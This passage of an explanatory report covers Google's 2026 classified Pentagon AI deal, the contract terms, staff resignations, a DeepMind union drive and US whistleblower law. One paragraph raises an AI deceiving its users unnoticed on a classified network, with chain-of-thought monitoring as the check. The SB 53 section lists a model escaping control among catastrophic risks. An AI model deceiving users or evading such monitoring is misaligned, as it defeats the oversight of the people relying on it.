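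The second standard forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles, risk scores or predictions about people whom investigators have not already identified individually. Investigators must have facts about the particular person, and membership of a group or nationality does not count. The rule covers data the government buys as well as data it intercepts, and an agency could not avoid it by defining "collection" narrowly. A judge would have to approve the analysis for Americans and for anyone in the United States. Non-Americans abroad would get weaker protection, with more exceptions in war zones, but Anthropic's red line had not covered them at all.

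Neither standard applies to ordinary storage and computing. The proposal would therefore not have covered Unit 8200's archive of phone calls unless the supplier also provided AI to search it. It also would not have covered plain cloud hosting for the immigration agencies whose conduct first prompted Turner to act.

Turner restricted where models could run so that the standards could be enforced. A model used for targeting or for analysing individuals would have to run on the company's servers or on a customer's servers with a live connection to the company. The company could then monitor its use and suspend the service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. On isolated networks, customers could have only narrow models for jobs such as translation or predicting when vehicles need repair. Engineers would first try to remove the model's other abilities so thoroughly that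 restoring them would not be worthwhile. Licences would expire after 12 months.

These terms would have kept general-purpose Gemini off isolated classified networks, and the Pentagon was very unlikely to accept them. Its officials had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and Turner wanted Google to have that power. He allowed for milder restrictions where a sudden cut-off would endanger personnel, but commanders would still have depended on the judgement of Google's executives. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused, but he thinks Google could then have turned down the deal, and might earlier have taken a joint position with OpenAI and Anthropic.

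The committee, called the Review Body, would have seven members appointed by the chief scientist. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to government or work with it, with one outside specialist in a field such as the law of war. They would normally have ten business days to assess a contract that might involve targeting or profiling. If they found that it broke a standard, the chief scientist or chief executive could still go ahead after explaining why in writing. An annual report to all AI staff would give the number of times this had happened. Employees could ask about the status of a project they were working on, and if executives had overruled the committee, the company could not make them continue.

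Turner wanted to prevent Google from dropping the scheme as easily as it had dropped its weapons exclusion. Management could abolish the committee, but only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings against contracts. Cutting its budget or leaving seats empty would require the same notice. If the chief scientist left, the committee's chair would take over the power to appoint members. Turner also included provisions he was willing to lose in negotiation, such as a right to take serious disagreements to the board.

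Specialists in military and surveillance law had reviewed drafts of the proposal. Turner writes that they praised it, though he quotes only one verdict, "actually pretty good", from an unnamed expert. The proposal's main weakness is that its chief penalty for overruling a finding was publicity inside the company. A count of overruled findings would embarrass executives only if their staff could act on it, and the staff had just failed to stop the largest decision of this kind that Google had faced. The right to leave a project might have mattered more, because it would protect engineers whose work the company needed.

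### What Google signed

The Information disclosed the agreement's terms on 28 April, citing one person. Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify them. A Pentagon official then confirmed the deal to Bloomberg. A person familiar with the matter said it was signed at 4 p.m. on the Monday, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*. Another official confirmed the "lawful use" wording in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google acknowledged it had amended its existing contract. The full text is not public.

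According to the reported wording, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including software that selects targets, without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The word "should" weakens the clause, because lawyers normally read "shall not" as a prohibition and "should not" as a recommendation or an expectation. A customer that ignores a recommendation has not broken the contract, so the supplier gains no right to end it. "Appropriate" weakens the clause further, because it resembles the wording of the Pentagon's directive, under which a decision to deploy a weapon can count as human judgement. The condition about oversight might also apply to surveillance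 as well as weapons, in which case the clause would not cover mass surveillance that somebody supervises.

Google seems to have asked for this language. Before the signing, The Information's *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties* reported that the company had proposed terms to prevent both uses without "appropriate" human oversight. The report does not reveal whether Google sought a binding promise and failed to get it, or wanted only a nonbinding statement. Turner is right that the reported clauses contain no binding concession to the objectors, but someone at Google did raise their two main concerns with the Pentagon.

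OpenAI's terms are also heavily qualified, but parts of them look easier to enforce. Under the company's published surveillance clause, as recorded by Washington Technology, the system "shall not be used" for unconstrained monitoring. Amendments in March covered purchased data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that OpenAI had apparently obtained some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google had none. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

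Suppose the Pentagon asked each company's model to identify protesters from purchased phone-location data. OpenAI could argue that this was deliberate tracking, which its amended contract forbids, and it could set its safety filters to block the request. Google could complain that both sides had agreed the Pentagon should not do this. If Gemini refused, the Pentagon could ask Google to help change the filters, and Bullock reads the agreement as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that prevented a lawful use.

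The comparison is limited because OpenAI has published only extracts from its contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undo its assurances. The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", wording that OpenAI says it rejected. On weapons, Google's clause is broader because it mentions target selection, while OpenAI's prohibition applies only where existing rules require human control. But Google's clause is a recommendation, which gives Google less to enforce than OpenAI has with its narrower prohibition.

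Google stressed that it was providing access to its commercial models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. But The Next Web points out that Google cannot see those requests or the answers on an isolated network. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own system, so employees can't learn much from the phrase "API access" about who can monitor the model. Google also presented the arrangement as not involving custom models, but a model is at least partly custom if engineers have changed its filters for one customer.

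Turner also worries that an AI could deceive its users unnoticed on a classified network, where this would be especially dangerous. Developers can look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a problem, but he argues that nobody with the right training is likely to do this on such a network. The military could train its own people to do it, and Turner hopes it will.

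### The letter and Google's reply

The Google employees who signed the letter to Pichai asked for more than Turner had proposed. They wanted Google to reject all classified work, because they saw no other way to guarantee that its AI would not contribute to serious harm. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power". L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* reported that the signatories came from DeepMind, the cloud business and other divisions, and that more than 20 were directors or vice presidents.

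Their reasoning holds if the only choice is between a general-purpose model that nobody at Google can monitor and no model. But refusing all classified work would also deny the armed forces help with translation or defending their networks. Turner thought this was the wrong limit, but he signed the letter because he preferred it to no limit. The letter went to Pichai on the day Google signed the agreement, so there was very little time for it to influence the decision.

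Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to support national security in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance. It said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This second statement closely follows the reported clause. In it, Google says how it thinks AI should be used but does not claim any power to ensure that use.

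Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded to the staff in a memo the next day. He wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, which relays a Financial Times report. This is a reasonable argument for working with the Pentagon, but it doesn't explain why Google accepted these particular terms, since Anthropic had also wanted to keep working with the Pentagon.

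Google had practical reasons to accept them. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and Anthropic's treatment showed the possible consequences of refusing. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority. The Pentagon therefore welcomed Google as a supplier but could easily do without it.

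Turner says he learned from a group chat at 11.45 p.m. that Google had signed the agreement. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Walker's memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, that many colleagues still did not know about it, and that the letter had about a thousand signatures. The researcher did not think Gemini could yet run inside a drone, because such models are too large and slow, but feared that the contract would set the terms for later systems that could.

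### The drone-swarm contest

On 28 April, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google had withdrawn from a different military project, a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google had submitted a successful entry, but told the government on 11 February that it would not continue. The decision followed an ethics review, according to internal records that Bloomberg saw.

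Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". Its spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, the full article as reposted by UAS Vision, reports that several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. Later stages of the contest would have covered "target-related awareness" and the drones' flight from "launch to termination". Anthropic had also applied, because it judged that its entry did not cross its own red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it.

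Google's withdrawal is the best evidence for Hassabis's claim that the company still weighs harms seriously. It came a year after Google removed its weapons exclusion, and it meant giving up a project the company had a real chance of winning. The records do not prove that the ethics review caused the withdrawal, but the staff's disappointment and the lack of any other explanation for the review fit that account better than the claim that Google suddenly lacked engineers. Turner accepts that the review process can sometimes stop a project.

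However, the reviewers knew what the drone contest was for. The larger agreement allows any lawful purpose, so the customer chooses the uses after the sale and need not disclose them. That leaves Google's reviewers very little to examine. A reviewer who would reject software for directing a drone swarm may never learn that an officer is using Gemini to help plan one.

### A seat at the table, and Turner's departure

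After DeepMind's sale to Google, Hassabis tried to protect its work by negotiating for a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis told his biographer that he had wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, but came to think a board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis, and that people would draw fixed lines in the wrong places. He decided to build trust within Google and earn a place "at the table", so he could help decide safety questions as they arose.

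Turner answers that the April agreement was the clearest test of this approach, and that Hassabis's position produced no binding protection. He argues that an executive faces the same pressure in a crisis as a board does, and also has shares in the company and friendships with colleagues to consider. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The drone contest might be an example, but there is no public evidence that Hassabis took part in that decision. Outsiders can't tell an influential executive from a powerless one if both stay silent, which is a good reason to prefer rules that leave a record.

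The agreement is also a hard test of anyone's influence, because the Pentagon was demanding the same freedom from every supplier. Even a determined executive might only have been able to persuade Google to refuse the deal, not to get stronger terms. Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway.

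Turner left on 9 June. He says he might have stayed a few months longer had Google not signed, but that after it did, he could not make himself do the work. On his last day he told colleagues that Hassabis's interview conflicted with the removal of the weapons exclusion. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and did not join another AI company. His resignation was a protest against a decision that was already public, and its main result was the detailed account he published afterwards, which includes terms that other companies or legislators can examine.

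He argued there that Dean, Hassabis and other signatories of the 2018 pledge should explain how staying was consistent with it, renounce it, or resign. They could answer that selling a general-purpose model is different from supporting autonomous weapons, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon uses Gemini in such a weapon. Turner thinks suppliers who give up the means of finding out cannot use their ignorance as a defense. I think his reply gives the signatories a good reason to explain themselves, but the pledge's word "support" is too vague to establish that they broke it.

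Fortune (2026) reported that Dean left Google in August with three other prominent researchers to found a company, Discovery Loop. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he said that outside a public company he could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the Pentagon. Military use of Gemini continued, and in August a Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of the model within four days of its commercial release.

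## Later resignations at Google and the union drive at DeepMind

In the six months after Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon, several more employees resigned and publicly cited the agreement as a reason. René Mayrhofer, who worked on the security of Google's Android phone software, told colleagues in May that he was leaving. The DeepMind researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October. The three objected to different things, and Google could have satisfied one of them without satisfying the others. Some of DeepMind's London staff were organising a union, which would let them press Google over military work without giving up their jobs.

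### René Mayrhofer and offensive war

Mayrhofer joined Google in 2017 as director of Android platform security and later became a principal engineer in the same field. He sent his farewell note on 18 May and afterwards published it on his website. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote "I am a pacifist" and said he had long ago decided not to work for armed forces "engaging in offensive warfare". He thought strictly defensive action was somewhat different.

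Better contract terms would not have resolved Mayrhofer's objection, which was to what the customer does. He also thought the word "lawful" offered little protection. According to TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*, he wrote that what the current US government treats as lawful had repeatedly turned out to violate international law. People who are not pacifists can share that worry, though officials would reply that it is up to courts and Congress to correct the government's reading of the law.

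Mayrhofer also wrote that Google had quietly dropped its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because its AI models use so much energy, and that he feared some of its AI products could be used for mass surveillance of Europeans. He was unhappy with how managers made such decisions: "None of this is being debated or communicated within the company." In his account, the Google he joined had encouraged open debate and had given up Pentagon work when staff objected. Neither eWeek nor TechSpot mentions a petition or formal complaint of his own before the farewell note. He may have seen little point in one, since more than 600 colleagues had just signed a letter without effect.

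Mayrhofer agreed to stay until 31 August to hand over his projects, but immediately stopped any work on AI systems that might fall under the agreement. He was also a professor at Johannes Kepler University in Austria, and he said that, unlike many of his colleagues, he did not depend on Google financially. Some colleagues who stayed may well have agreed with him but needed the salary, so their staying is weak evidence that they approved.

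### Andreas Kirsch and weak oversight

In the spring, while he still worked at DeepMind, Kirsch said publicly that he was "ashamed" of the decision to sign. He resigned in early October. He then told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for using AI responsibly in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

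Someone with this objection could accept a military contract that provided better oversight. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, had proposed controls that might have met the objection, including a review committee and a live connection that would let Google see how customers used its models. Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its AI, and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed it. His account matches the terms journalists reported in April, so he revealed no secret.

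Ifeng's *“我为自己的工作感到羞耻”* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the BBC's report, adds that Kirsch thought Google's oversight was too weak for it to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely. The connection is plausible, because executives who accept weak controls under commercial pressure now might do so again when more is at stake. But a failure to supervise one customer is limited evidence about how Google would supervise its own research, since it has full access to its own laboratories and none to the Pentagon's isolated networks.

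Kirsch gave up his job, and he had already taken a risk by criticising his employer under his own name.

### Sofia Liguori and general-purpose AI

Liguori, an Italian research engineer living in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she began to doubt her place at the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. Her last day was 20 October. She had also taken part in the union drive before resigning.

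She objected partly to who the customers were, telling Biddle that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people, or help to build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that she also objected to weak human oversight of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. She agreed with Kirsch on that point.

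Her broadest objection was to general-purpose AI. In her resignation letter, she wrote of "a fantasy world where AI can help decarbonize grids" and said that the kind of AI that companies are racing to develop would not create that world. She thought the race to deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would "definitely" be a net evil in present-day society.

The distinction between specialised and general systems matters for someone in her position. An engineer who improves a program that routes electricity has a fair idea of what the improvement is for, because the program can't rank targets. An engineer who makes a general model better at planning makes it better for both hospitals and armies, and has no say in which of them benefits more. This is also the best argument for building general models, because the same improvement can help with many useful jobs. Judging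 whether the overall effect will be good or bad requires a forecast about the whole economy, and Liguori wrote about it in the letter with more certainty than anyone can have.

Google could in principle have resolved Kirsch's objection by obtaining stronger controls, and the main part of Mayrhofer's by leaving military work. Even both changes together would not have resolved Liguori's last objection.

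### Speaking despite a lifelong ban on criticism

Liguori believed her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She told the BBC that she spoke anyway because she thought it important for people to know what was happening and did not consider stating facts to be criticism. She later told Steinhorn that "criticism is not disparagement."

The argument about facts would cover a statement that Google had signed a classified agreement, but it would hardly cover her prediction of a net evil. To voice her opinions, she had to rely on the distinction between criticism and disparagement or accept the risk of breaking the contract. A court might not enforce such a clause, but the clause can still keep people quiet if they can't afford to test it in court.

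She also released DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which contains the clause. Mayrhofer and Kirsch had mainly explained their objections to a deal that was already public, but the agreement gave outsiders new information about why they might hear so little criticism from DeepMind. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked and found no other leading AI company with such a restrictive clause. She therefore risked a legal claim as well as her job, and under the clause's wording the legal risk would last for life.

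Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of reprisals and of damaging their careers, and that employees felt watched and unable to speak. Google responded that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against any form of retaliation. It added that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its acceptable use policy and AI principles.

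Google can have a policy against retaliation and staff can still fear it. The policy helps an employee whom a manager dismisses for making a complaint, but it helps much less when someone misses a promotion and can't prove why. Staff had also seen Google dismiss employees after the 2024 Nimbus sit-ins, which Google attributed to disruption. Kirsch, however, said publicly that he was ashamed and still had his job months later. Liguori's description is one person's account, but the current employees who spoke to Steinhorn and to Fortune about the union would do so only anonymously, which suggests that others were worried too.

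The review process doesn't answer Kirsch's objection, because the Pentagon chooses the uses after Google's reviewers have finished.

### Other departures, and what has changed at Google

The BBC reported that other staff had left over military work or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) had already reported in August that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the April agreement.

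DeepMind's staffing figures don't show whether people left over military work. Fortune reported estimates by Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, that DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. The ratio could have fallen that far without any increase in resignations, for example if 100 people left in each quarter and hiring dropped from 1,200 to 200. Of those who left in the most recent 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Anthropic's share isn't clear evidence of support for its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because Anthropic had also been growing very fast, and OpenAI has a classified agreement of its own.

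On 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios described delayed models, departing researchers and competition, as well as the protests, as background to the change, so there is no good reason to treat it as a response to the resignations.

There is no publicly known change to the Pentagon agreement since the October resignations. Fortune reported that Google had told staff in a spring memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. The reported concession is to DeepMind's own employees. Steinhorn writes that, because of Liguori's campaign, the company is looking to amend the lifelong ban on disparagement in existing employment contracts. Steinhorn relied on Liguori and anonymous union supporters, and the company had not yet made the change on 1 December.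 If it does, Liguori's former colleagues will be able to criticise the agreement more easily, which may matter more in the long run than the loss of one engineer who worked on power grids.

### The London union drive

In May 2024, before the union drive, about 200 DeepMind staff, roughly 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons exclusion from its AI principles. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 London employees of DeepMind had been seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), partly because of that change and partly because of Google's work for Israel.

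On 5 May 2026, a week after news of the Pentagon agreement broke, the organisers wrote to management asking it to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 staff. The letter gave Google ten working days to agree or accept mediated talks. According to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), the CWU said the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. They also wanted Google to restore the exclusions it had removed, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

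*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that only CWU members at DeepMind voted on unionising, and that there was no vote among employees in general. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) mistakenly attributed the 98 per cent vote in favour to DeepMind's UK workers as a whole. The result is evidence that people who had already joined the union were united behind the request, but it reveals very little about their colleagues.

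The campaign threatened in-person protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. One researcher told Nolan that staff influence had always worked indirectly, by making controversial projects more trouble for the company than they were worth.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported on 20 May. By 1 December the London staff were due to vote soon, though Steinhorn gives no date. The unions would represent about 1,200 people if more voted yes than no. Organisers hope over half of the staff will take part. If exactly half did, 301 yes votes would win, but a union that only a quarter of the staff had voted for would find it hard to organise an effective strike.

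The organisers took some inspiration from Serbia's student protest movement, which avoided having a recognisable leader. This approach suits people who fear reprisals, because their employer has no leader to single out. But it may also make it harder to win over colleagues who want to know who would negotiate for them. Many of the organisers joined because of Israel's use of the technology in Gaza, while one told Steinhorn that the larger concern was AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, and counted the United States among them.

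### What a union can demand

Unlike someone who has resigned, a union can offer Google its members' continued work in return for a change, and can make the same demand again next year. It can also ask for things that would be no use to a departing employee, such as a contractual right to refuse a task or a seat on the body that reviews contracts.

DeepMind's managers argue that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company takes. They are largely right if the company is forced to recognise the union. Under Britain's Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer in that position must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to include other subjects. A recognised union can also request information it needs for bargaining, but the Act exempts information whose disclosure would harm national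 security, which probably covers much of a classified contract.

A union can get round the limit on bargaining by calling a strike, which does not require recognition. To avoid liability, it must hold a proper ballot, and the dispute must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of duties. A court might well treat a strike intended to stop Google from supplying the Pentagon as political and therefore unprotected. A strike for the right to refuse military tasks would be much more likely to be protected, because it would concern employees' own duties.

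If Google agreed to that right, it could become a term in each person's employment contract. An engineer Google fired for declining a targeting project could then sue for breach of contract. Mayrhofer dropped work that might fall under the agreement only after he had decided to leave. A colleague with this right could refuse such work and stay.

The right would be easiest to use when a task is clearly military. For example, a researcher could decline if Google asked them to loosen Gemini's filters for the Pentagon. But improving how Gemini reads maps for ordinary customers is not a military task, even though the Pentagon may receive the improvement in the next version. To cover that work, the right would have to let people stop working on Gemini altogether, which Google is unlikely to grant.

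A right to refuse also would not stop Google from giving the task to someone else. In 2018, nine of its engineers refused to build the air gap that sensitive government work required. In May 2025, according to EconoTimes, Google Cloud announced that its air-gapped equipment had Pentagon authorisation for classified work, and that customers could use Gemini even at the Top Secret level.

A strike could affect more of the work. Liguori argued that companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance, though she did not think one was close. The copy of Gemini on a classified network would keep running, so a strike would mainly affect new versions. That could still hurt Google, which in August was already months late with Gemini 3.5 Pro. But Google also develops Gemini in California, where staff would not be part of the London union's bargaining group, so a London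 strike could slow the work but probably not halt it.

Ending military use may be unfair to some employees who think democracies should have the best AI. It would stop them from doing work they believe in because their colleagues object to it. An individual right to refuse would still let them take that work.

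## What the law protects when AI staff speak out

Most of the objections that AI staff have raised to military work have no whistleblower protection, because the law mainly protects people who report a broken rule or a specific danger. A contract that lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose does not by itself break a rule or create such a danger. In most of the United States, a private employer can fire someone for any reason that no statute forbids, so an engineer who tells a newspaper that such a contract is wrong usually has no legal claim if the company fires her. The First Amendment protected Anthropic from punishment by the government, but it does not limit what a private company may do to its staff.

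The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if no law has been broken. Protection for private-sector workers depends on the kind of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception. An employee has to find a law that fits her employer, her job, what she knows and whom she wants to tell. This section is general information, not legal advice. Anyone considering a disclosure should see a lawyer first, because telling the wrong person can forfeit the protection.

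### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff at companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A firm that only builds targeting software around someone else's model is probably not covered. Even at a covered company, the special protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but a sales engineer who has read all the Pentagon's requirements probably would not.

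These employees may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder if a person did it. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

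Very little of the dispute over military AI fits this definition. If errors in a targeting tool killed ten civilians in each of 20 strikes, 200 people would die without any single incident reaching the threshold. Having a person approve each strike might also count as meaningful oversight. A fully autonomous attack that killed 60 people would fall outside the definition if the US government had acted lawfully. The exclusion does not mention foreign governments, so a sale to another country's army could qualify if it met the other conditions.

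Covered employees can also report breaches of SB 53's rules, which may be more useful to them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A researcher who learned that her company had skipped a promised safety test to meet a Pentagon deadline could report the broken promise without showing that the military work was dangerous. However, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract.

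She could report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate, but not to the press. If the company then punished her, she would only have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with supporting internal reports and requiring employers to tell staff about their rights.

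Other employees in California can still use an older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects people who report a suspected violation of law to the government or to a superior, and people who refuse to take part in one.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would cover reports of breaches of federal law involving AI, security failures that might let someone steal an advanced system, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal or reach a minimum number of deaths.

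An engineer who found that a targeting model often mistook ambulances for missile launchers would have a good case under this bill, because unreliable software can endanger an army's own operations as well as civilians. The bill would still not cover an engineer whose only objection was that the model should not help to kill people.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and responsible people inside the company. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. Staff could not sign these rights away or be forced into private arbitration.

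In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase about failing to respond appropriately is a weakness. A whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and an employer could cite even a cosmetic response in its defense. They also want to protect people who refuse unlawful orders, outside researchers who test a developer's models, and employees whose visas depend on their jobs, and to allow public disclosure where other reports have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

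They also want the bill to mention equity, because courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in shares, and is out of work for a year. Double back pay would be $2 million if the shares counted, but only $600,000 if they didn't, which is less than the $1 million she would have earned by saying nothing and keeping her job.

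It can also be hard to prove why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. That would help whistleblowers whose employers invent a reason, but would also make it harder to dismiss someone for genuine misconduct soon after a report.

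In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both versions were still proposals in August. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, also includes whistleblower protections. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) describes them as leading state rules raised to a national standard. If the drafters copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, the federal definition would also exclude most military uses.

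### Employees of defence contractors

A 1986 law, now 10 U.S.C. 4701, already protects staff at companies that hold Pentagon contracts. According to govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a contractor may not punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a breach of law connected with a defence contract. The same protection covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law could protect an AI engineer who reported that her company had hidden a model's poor test results from the Pentagon.

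It would be much less useful to someone who objected to an official policy of using AI for targeting. An "abuse of authority" has to be arbitrary and inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or the successful performance of the contract. An objector could call this use a danger to public safety, but it is uncertain whether a court would count foreign civilians near a target as part of the "public".

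The form of the agreement may matter too. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement outside most procurement law, and it isn't clear that this counts as a "contract" under this statute. Google also holds an ordinary Pentagon cloud contract, so its staff should count as employees of a contractor either way.

The statute lists seven permitted recipients:

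- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office
- a Pentagon employee who oversees the contract
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- someone at the company who is responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct

Journalists are not on the list. A team leader may not be either, if dealing with misconduct is not part of the job.

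An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general has 180 days to report, and may take another 180 if the employee agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to order a remedy, such as reinstatement with back pay. If the agency refuses or does nothing, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury. She could therefore go up to 390 days without a salary before she can sue.

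The law does not apply to elements of the intelligence community or to reports about their activities. That excludes much work for two Pentagon agencies, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, lets contractors' staff report wrongdoing at such agencies to officials including inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. It leaves enforcement to the executive branch, so an employee has no comparable right to a jury trial.

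### Fraud on the government or investors

If a developer knowingly lies to the Pentagon to get paid, an insider can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. She files the case in secret while the Justice Department investigates, and normally receives 15 to 30 per cent of any money recovered. The act also protects her job. She could sue over invented accuracy figures for a model, but not over a model that performs as promised, even if she objects to its purpose.

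Securities law offers a similar route when a company misleads investors about its military work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff at public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a superior. Narrow readings weakened the law at first. According to Gitau and colleagues, two senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it covers contractors' employees too.

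The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger remedies and, in large cases, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties. But it protects staff from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the former Google employee did about the company's help for an Israeli contractor. Such a complaint must concern a false or misleading company statement that mattered to investors.

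### Collective protest and refusal on grounds of conscience

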